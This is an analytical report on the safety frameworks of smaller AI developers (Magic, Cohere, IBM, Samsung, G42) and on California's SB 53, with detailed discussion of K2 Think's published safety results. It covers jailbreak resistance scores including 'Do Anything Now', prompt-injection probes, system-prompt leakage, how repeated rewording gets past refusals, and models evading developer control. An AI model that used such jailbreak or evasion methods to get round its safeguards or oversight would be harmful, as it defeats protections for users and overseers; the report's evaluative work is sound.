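Magic can raise the 50% mark if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. Its board has to approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. This makes some sense, because if people can already download better coding models and nothing terrible has happened, another model at 50% probably adds little danger. But the evidence would be about other companies' models, and a Magic model with the same coding score could be much better at hacking.

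There is little reason to raise the threshold anyway. A low threshold only means that Magic runs some evaluations sooner than it might have needed to, whereas one that rose with the frontier might never trigger tests at a company that stayed slightly behind.

In METR's December 2025 edition, the threshold was still 50%. Magic also still promised to publish a full set of safeguards later, and its two examples of what it might use on deployed models were refusals and output monitoring. A model that scored above 50% would have required Magic to add a full system of evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy. The absence of that system suggests that Magic had not finished training such a model by then, or that it had and was late updating the policy.

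It would be odd if Magic had no such model. Sequoia Capital says the company is "training frontier models", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly reached the threshold by mid-2024, so a coding model that still fell short at the end of 2025 would probably not have been at the frontier. But Sequoia is an investor in Magic and may be describing an ambition, or a model that was still being trained. Magic's board should be receiving the scores every quarter, so the company could resolve the question by publishing the latest one.

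## Other smaller signatories, including those without a published framework

Magic uses its coding benchmark to decide when to start looking for dangerous abilities. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, deliberately leaves most of those abilities out of its framework. Cohere's is the only one of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison listed as not covering biological or chemical weapons. IBM and Samsung published documents that set no limits for severe risks, and six other smaller signatories appear to have published no framework.

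### Cohere's two kinds of harm

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) divides the risks from a model's output into malicious use, such as cybercrime and child sexual exploitation, and unintended harm in ordinary use, where inaccurate or biased output can hurt someone. Cohere also looks for threats to its own systems, such as theft of a model or tampering with training data.

It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in the businesses that use its models. It gives four examples:

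| Harm | Setting | Type | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | Ordinary use | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Ordinary use | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Writing stories with an AI assistant | Malicious use | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Writing code for a cybercrime | Malicious use | Low | High to very high |

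Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely because employers usually control what their staff do with internal tools. This reasoning applies better to employees than to strangers who open an online account, and Cohere says many of its users start by building applications through its API. Cohere monitors for abuse where it can see how people use its models, and closes abusers' accounts. When a customer runs a model on its own servers, Cohere can't see the data, so the customer has to monitor for abuse.

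Cohere doesn't explain how to combine the two ratings, so it is unclear whether malware, which is unlikely but very harmful, should get more attention than insecure code. NVIDIA's formula has serious faults, but it at least produces a ranking.

### The résumé example, from training to launch

Suppose a hospital uses a Cohere model on its private cloud to summarise job applications. Cohere rates discrimination as likely here because a large body of research has documented such discrimination. It rates the severity as high because an applicant could miss out on a job, and whole groups could suffer if many employers used the tool.

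Cohere tries to reduce the risk during training by rebalancing data that represents some groups poorly. It tests for bias with benchmarks such as BOLD, and for harmful output in the languages its customers use. It also checks for needless refusals. A model that refused to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones would put the applicants who wrote them at a disadvantage.

Before launch, Cohere compares the new model with the previous version and considers the new one acceptable if the tests show "no significant regressions". For example, if the old model left a relevant qualification out of 3% of men's résumés and 5% of women's, a new model with the same error rates would pass. If the rate for women rose to 9%, Cohere would have to investigate and fix the problem before launch. The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority delegated by the chief executive.

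This rule is easy to apply, and it can delay a launch. METR doesn't credit Cohere with having conditions for halting deployment, which seems a little harsh, since a model that was clearly less safe than the last one would have to wait. But the rule only compares each model with its predecessor, so the hospital's unfair 3% and 5% could stay acceptable forever. Several small declines could also add up to a large one without any of them being "significant".

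The rule is even less suitable for dangerous capabilities. A model that gets much better at chemistry counts as improved under this rule, so there would be nothing to fix. Cohere would notice a problem only if it also tested whether the model refused requests for help with chemical weapons, and it doesn't list such a test.

### Why Cohere leaves out weapons and loss of control

Cohere mentions nuclear and radiological weapons, biological risk, autonomy and self-replication only when it describes how other companies approach safety. When it announced its framework on 11 February 2025, it said it was "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

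Cohere argues in its framework that research on these dangers is immature and often does not explain clearly how the harm would happen. It says that studies of biological risk concentrate on access to information, ignore the other steps needed to cause harm, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

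The point about biology was fair in early 2025. Answering questions about a virus doesn't show that a model could help a beginner grow one. But other developers were already working on better tests. METR describes how Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

Weak studies also leave the size of a risk unknown rather than showing that it is small, and Cohere can't learn much about its own models by waiting for other people's research. Its method also starts by concentrating on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", so Cohere may never rate the severity of an unlikely catastrophe.

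Serious cyberattacks now belong in Cohere's framework by the company's own standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. This ability has been observed, although in another company's model. Cohere already lists malware as a harm, so it could test its models for this ability without changing its principles.

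Cohere lists "excessive agency" among the risks of deployed models, which is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control. The term usually means giving a system more permissions or freedom to act than it needs. Cohere's safeguards include human review and isolated customer environments, which would help contain an agent that made mistakes. But Cohere mentions no test of whether a model would try to escape those limits.

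### What IBM and Samsung published

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes IBM's ethics principles, its internal governance programme and a guide to the responsible use of its Granite models. The guide's four steps are preparing data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening for vulnerabilities, and improving it after feedback. IBM also lists its research partnerships and its free tools for detecting bias and other risks.

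IBM names no severe risks and sets no thresholds. The third step might reveal, for example, that a new Granite model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, but IBM doesn't say which results would stop a release. It also favours releasing models openly, which would make a mistake hard to reverse. IBM's current website describes a Responsible Technology and Governance Framework, which builds on the same governance programme. Despite its name, this framework is about general AI governance.

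Samsung's on-device AI Safety Framework covers AI that runs on a phone or household appliance instead of a remote server. It is more of a procedure, in which testers plan which threats to look for, choose public benchmarks and comparison models, and then attack the model in an isolated test environment. The benchmarks cover toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. If the testers find a problem, the developers might retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers check it again.

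This process could work for severe risks if Samsung added tests for them and decided which results were unacceptable. Samsung has taken a small step in that direction on its website, where its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, lists "dangerous information" among the risks the company evaluates. Samsung doesn't define the term, which could include weapons advice.

Samsung also writes on that page that it has fulfilled the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing its safety framework. The pledge is a broader promise that companies made in the same week as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung may have confused the two, since the frontier commitments, not the pledge, required a framework before the Paris summit. It doesn't claim on the page to have met the frontier commitments.

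METR mentions both companies' documents in its list of frameworks but counts neither among the twelve. It says IBM summarized its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". The commitments, in the copy held by AGORA, call for a framework focused on severe risks, so METR is right to leave these documents out of its count.

Little separates them from Cohere's framework, though. It also has no capability thresholds, and METR finds only four of its nine common elements there, the fewest of the twelve. But Cohere does rate the severity of specific harms, set a condition for launch and explain why it leaves out the larger risks, so readers can at least evaluate its reasoning.

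IBM and Samsung could reasonably argue that their models are too far behind the leaders to pose severe risks. They could still have kept the promise by publishing a short document that said so and explained what would change if their models caught up. NVIDIA did roughly this when it published a method for frontier models and said it had none in development.

### Six companies with no known framework

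The remaining six smaller signatories have no known framework, so there are no risk domains to report. The table's middle column gives the latest date on which an outside organisation reported that a company had no framework. "None found" in the last column is a weaker claim, because a company could have published something that went unnoticed.

| Company | Reported to have no framework | From then to October 2026 |
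|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | 3 June 2026, Future of Life Institute | None found |
| Mistral AI | December 2025, METR | None found |
| MiniMax | December 2025, METR | None found |
| 01.AI | December 2025, METR | None found |
| Technology Innovation Institute | December 2025, METR | None found |
| Inflection AI | December 2025, METR | None found |

The evidence that a signatory has no published framework is strongest for Zhipu, which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, identifies as the company now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai has no published framework, and Z.ai could have corrected this when it answered the institute's survey. Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents and reducing threats from its internal use of AI. But the institute's reviewers criticise it for relying on government guidance to deal with existential risk, a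 strategy they call "complete passivity".

The institute is less definite about Mistral. In the same index, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, it recommends that Mistral publish a "full" safety framework, so a partial one may exist. It gives Mistral an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of nine companies. Mistral has another reason to publish a framework, since it has signed the EU's code of practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

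The other four are harder to check because the institute's index doesn't cover them. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese companies, and people abroad could easily miss a document in Chinese. Any of the six could also have an internal policy, but the Seoul commitments called for a published one.

### How California defines a catastrophic risk

The Seoul commitments have no penalty for a company that publishes nothing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is now law and requires some developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can impose civil penalties on those that don't.

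The amount of damage (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident) is only part of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- Giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that either is a cyberattack or would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
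- Evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item is narrow. If a hacker used a model to find weaknesses in a power grid but directed each step of the attack, the model would not be acting without oversight, so the attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. Biased hiring also falls outside the definition, although it is one of Cohere's main concerns and one of NVIDIA's four hazards for frontier models.

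The law also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer could cite a textbook, but not another company's chatbot, to show that its model added no risk.

### Which of these companies the law covers

The duty to publish a framework applies only to a "large frontier developer". This is a developer that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions don't mention where a developer is based, though the law could be difficult to enforce against a company with no business in California.

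None of the companies in this section is publicly known to meet both tests, and neither is G42, NVIDIA, Naver or Magic. The law may still cover some of them, since they don't generally disclose how much computation they use.

The computing threshold is high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a company that makes small changes to someone else's very large model probably isn't covered, because the test is based on the computation the company itself has used or intends to use.

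NVIDIA, IBM, Samsung and Naver easily pass the revenue test, and G42 probably does, so their status under SB 53 depends on how much computation they use to train their models. NVIDIA seems the most likely to use enough, because it has both the money and the chips. Its statement that it had no frontier models in development doesn't rule this out, because even a mediocre model can be a frontier model under SB 53 if its training used enough computation.

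Most of the start-ups probably have too little revenue to pass the test. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* reports that MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. It would have needed almost $450 million more in the last three months to pass the test for 2026. Magic, Cohere and Mistral are private companies and probably fall short as well. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government research body in Abu Dhabi, so it's unclear what would count as its revenue.

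A start-up that passed only the computing test would have lighter duties. If Magic trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, when deploying it, and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also could not legally make materially false statements about how it managed catastrophic risk. Magic would not have to publish a framework, but it could break the law by lying about whether it had followed its existing policy.

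A company that passed both tests would have to change more. NVIDIA would have to explain how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, including the ability to evade human control, which is missing from its four hazards. A covered company also has to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. If this rule had applied to Naver in July 2026, the company would have had to give a reason for dropping loss of control from its framework.

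Lawmakers intended to leave most smaller companies out. According to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

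## What the companies have tested and published

SB 53 isn't known to bind G42, NVIDIA, Naver or Magic, so published test results are the best evidence of whether their frameworks have any effect. G42 has published a transparency report and helped launch two versions of K2 Think, a reasoning model whose developers released safety results. Those results mostly show how often the model refused harmful requests, whereas G42's thresholds depend on how much help a model could give with such requests if it didn't refuse them.

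### Refusal tests and capability tests

In a refusal test, testers give a model harmful requests and count how many it declines or answers safely. In a capability test, they first try to stop the model from refusing, then check whether it can do the harmful task and how well.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Suppose testers ask two models to write exploits for 100 programs with known security flaws. Model A refuses 90 times. Model B refuses 10 times, but none of its exploits works. The testers then retrain both models not to refuse, and A writes 40 working exploits while B still writes none. A is therefore the more dangerous model if someone gets around its refusals, though they protect people until then.

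G42's framework needs both capability tests and refusal tests, at different steps. A capability test shows whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once it has, refusal tests help show whether the safeguards work, especially if the testers also try jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, capability tests matter much more, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing.

### The X-Risks Leaderboard

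In February 2025, G42 announced its framework along with something close to a capability test, the X-Risks Leaderboard. G42 described the leaderboard as an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The framework has no chemical threshold, so an alarming chemistry score wouldn't oblige G42 to do anything.

G42 didn't explain the tests in its announcement. The three subjects match those in WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, so G42 may have used that or something like it, though this is only a guess. If it's right, the leaderboard measured what models know, which is a rough measure of capability because a model that can pick the right answer about a toxin can't necessarily help someone make it.

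Seven web searches did not turn up the leaderboard's own page, so it is unclear which models it ranked or whether G42 still maintains it. Eight months after the launch, G42 published a case study on its role in AI evaluation that described two other leaderboards but not this one, which may mean the company has lost interest in it.

### G42's transparency report

The case study is in G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, dated October 2025. Despite the promised "risk assessments", it is mainly about how G42 organises its work, and it contains no biological or cyber results for any model.

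The two leaderboards it does describe measure other things. MEDIC, from G42's sister company M42, rates medical language models on five qualities, including clinical safety and medical reasoning, without needing reference answers. AraGen rates Arabic answers on correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These ratings are useful for choosing a hospital assistant or an Arabic chatbot, but they wouldn't show that a model could help a beginner grow a pathogen. AraGen's harmlessness score might drop if the model gave such advice freely.

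G42 also requires both automated and manual red-teaming. It mentions new benchmarks for "misinformation and security-related prompts", which it says are still developing, but gives no prompt counts, failure rates or examples of what testers found.

The report gives more detail on who can stop a project. Teams must assess risks before development and again before launch, and a special committee reviews frontier models and sensitive uses. If the committee thinks a proposed system is too risky and nobody can reduce the risk, the project does not go ahead. This rule is firmer than the framework's promise to "restrict" deployment. G42 doesn't disclose how many projects the committee has reviewed or stopped, so it's impossible to tell whether the rule has ever made a difference.

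G42 repeats its claim that its framework has thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", although the framework it published eight months earlier has no such threshold. It also still refers to its external audits in the future tense.

G42's *Publications* page dates the report 7 October 2025. G42 intends to update it every year, so a second edition is due about now. That edition would be a natural place to publish the missing results, or at least to explain what happened to the leaderboard.

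### K2 Think's refusals in 2025

Far more detailed results are available for K2 Think. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and G42 launched the first version, an open-source reasoning system with 32 billion parameters, on 9 September 2025 (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). MBZUAI researchers developed the model and credit G42 with providing computing infrastructure and expertise in evaluation and safety. It's unclear whether G42 counts K2 Think as one of its frontier models, which would bring it under the framework.

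The K2 Think team ran 23 public safety benchmarks, taking 100 test cases from each, and scored how safely the model responded. It sorted the benchmarks into four areas:

| Area | What the team tested | Average safe score | Lowest score in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk content | Refusing direct requests for harmful material | 83% | 49%, on situations involving physical harm |
| Conversation | Staying safe over several turns | 89% | 73%, on one of the three dialogue tests |
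| Cybersecurity and data | Not leaking information or helping with attacks | 56% | 35%, on keeping its hidden instructions secret |
| Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get around its safety training | 72% | 37%, on harmful instructions hidden inside a task |

The average across the four areas is 75%. The team calls this a solid baseline but admits that the model needs work on cybersecurity and jailbreaks.

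The result closest to one of G42's thresholds is on requests for help with cyberattacks, where the model scored 47%. It gave help that it should have withheld in roughly half of the cases. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true score could be from 37% to 57%, which is poor even at the top of the range.

But the score doesn't show that K2 Think was near G42's cyber threshold, which a model reaches only if it can automate powerful attacks. A model can fail this test by agreeing to write a clumsy phishing email or by writing an exploit that doesn't run. Someone would have to test the model's help to find out how much harm it could do.

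The team's averages are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. K2 Think scored 96% against one type of jailbreak but only 43% against "Do Anything Now", a well-known trick in which the user tells the model to play a character with no rules. G42's level 2 safeguards are supposed to hold against even a determined user, so the worst scores are more relevant to them than the 72% average. Even the worst scores cover many kinds of harmful request, most of them far less serious than a request for help with a weapon.

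The team said it was working to improve how the model handles cyber and physical risks in the version it hosts for the public. Those improvements wouldn't change the copies that others had already downloaded.

### What K2 Think could do

The team put much more effort into measuring K2 Think's abilities in mathematics, coding and science. Each score is an average over 16 runs. The table compares K2 Think with three other models on LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark in Magic's policy, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

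| Model | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 64.0% | 71.1% |
| NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, high setting | 82.7% | 86.0% |

These tests measure capabilities, but the capabilities aren't dangerous in themselves. A good GPQA score shows that a model knows a lot of science, not that it can help with laboratory work.

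The scores could still be a starting point for the comparison with a safer outside model in G42's first round of tests. K2 Think did worse than GPT-OSS 120B on both benchmarks. If evaluators had found GPT-OSS 120B definitively below G42's biological threshold, a similar comparison on biology benchmarks might have been enough to clear K2 Think. That comparison would have been easy to run and publish.

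The mathematics results show why the second round would need more care. The trained model on its own scored 66.5% on problems from a Harvard-MIT competition. When the team had it work from a plan and choose the best of three answers, the score rose to 73.8% without any change to its weights. The team also tried more than 30 system prompts, which made almost no difference. G42 promises this sort of effort when it tests for dangerous capabilities. A biology test that gave K2 Think one attempt and no plan could similarly understate its ability.

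### K2 Think V2

MBZUAI, G42 and the chip company Cerebras released a second version in January 2026, according to MBZUAI (2026). It has 70 billion parameters and is fully open, including its training data and code.

The safety results are better. The team tested the model with a tool called libra-eval, which probably comes from the project behind *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), a ranking that gives weight to both safety and capability. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) summarises the results and links to a fuller safety report:

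| Area | Examples | Safety rate | MBZUAI's risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Violence, hate, crime, medicine | 98.2% | Low |
| Truthfulness and reliability | Misinformation, deception | 98.0% | Low |
| Societal alignment | Discrimination, bias, toxicity | 97.3% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | Privacy, personal information, physical safety | 83.0% | Critical |

The areas differ from those of 2025, so the averages aren't comparable. Physical safety, for example, has moved from high-risk content to data and infrastructure. None of the areas mentions biological or chemical weapons, which would presumably come under crime if the benchmarks included them.

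MBZUAI released the model despite a "critical" rating. Its summary doesn't define the rating or connect it to G42's thresholds. Since the rated area includes leaks of personal information, "critical" may refer to problems well short of a catastrophe. The rating would be more useful with a rule for what happens when a model receives it.

MBZUAI also reports that the model refused 89.5% of requests to generate exploits, which it describes as an improvement of over 66% on previous releases. The earlier rate would have been about 54% if that is a relative increase, or about 23% if it is in percentage points. The first K2 Think scored 47% on requests for help with cyberattacks, which matches neither figure, so MBZUAI may have used a different test or compared the model with a different release.

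Even at 89.5%, an attacker who keeps rewording a request may well get through. If each rewording had an independent 10.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten versions would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.895¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next, so the true figure is probably lower.

MBZUAI says that V2, unlike its predecessor, does not refuse too many harmless requests. Any model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so a high score is more meaningful when the model still answers harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

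V2 also improved in ways that could matter for misuse. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that its hallucination rate on one benchmark was 52%, compared with 89% for the model MBZUAI had built it on. Its score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. These improvements help almost everyone who uses the model, but they would also help a beginner following instructions for something dangerous, who can't tell when a model has made up a step. None of the refusal scores would reflect these improvements.

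MBZUAI says the model is not yet tuned to use software tools. This makes it poorly suited to carrying out a cyberattack on its own. MBZUAI plans to add tool use and agentic abilities, and that would be a good time to run the capability tests for G42's cyber threshold.

### What the tools of NVIDIA, Naver and Magic measure

The difference between refusal and capability also helps interpret the other three companies' results. How their newest models perform is separate from what their tools can detect.

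NVIDIA's Garak scanner sends a model batches of prompts, known as probes, and uses automatic detectors to check the answers. The probes include known jailbreaks, attempts to extract private data, and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Garak reports a failure rate for each probe, so it mainly measures how easily someone can make a model misbehave. A probe that asks for malware can record a failure when the model writes some code, even if the code doesn't work.

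A scan is more useful for some of the hazards on NVIDIA's list than for others. If a model writes insulting things about an ethnic group, the answer itself does the harm, and a tester needs only to read it. For cyber offence and CBRN weapons, the harm depends on whether the model's help works, which a scan can't determine. An MR score on a model card wouldn't show this either, because NVIDIA doesn't base the score on tests for the four hazards.

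Naver's N-ASET toolkit is similarly limited because it rates a model's answers, not what an agent does with its permissions. If Naver published results from a quarterly loss-of-control review under its 2024 framework, readers would need to know whether it had tested the model's answers or an agent's actions.

Magic's trigger, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, tests capability, but only in ordinary programming. The K2 Think results suggest that 50% had become a low threshold by September 2025. K2 Think and NVIDIA's 32-billion-parameter Nemotron both exceeded it, and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model than either, scored 73%.
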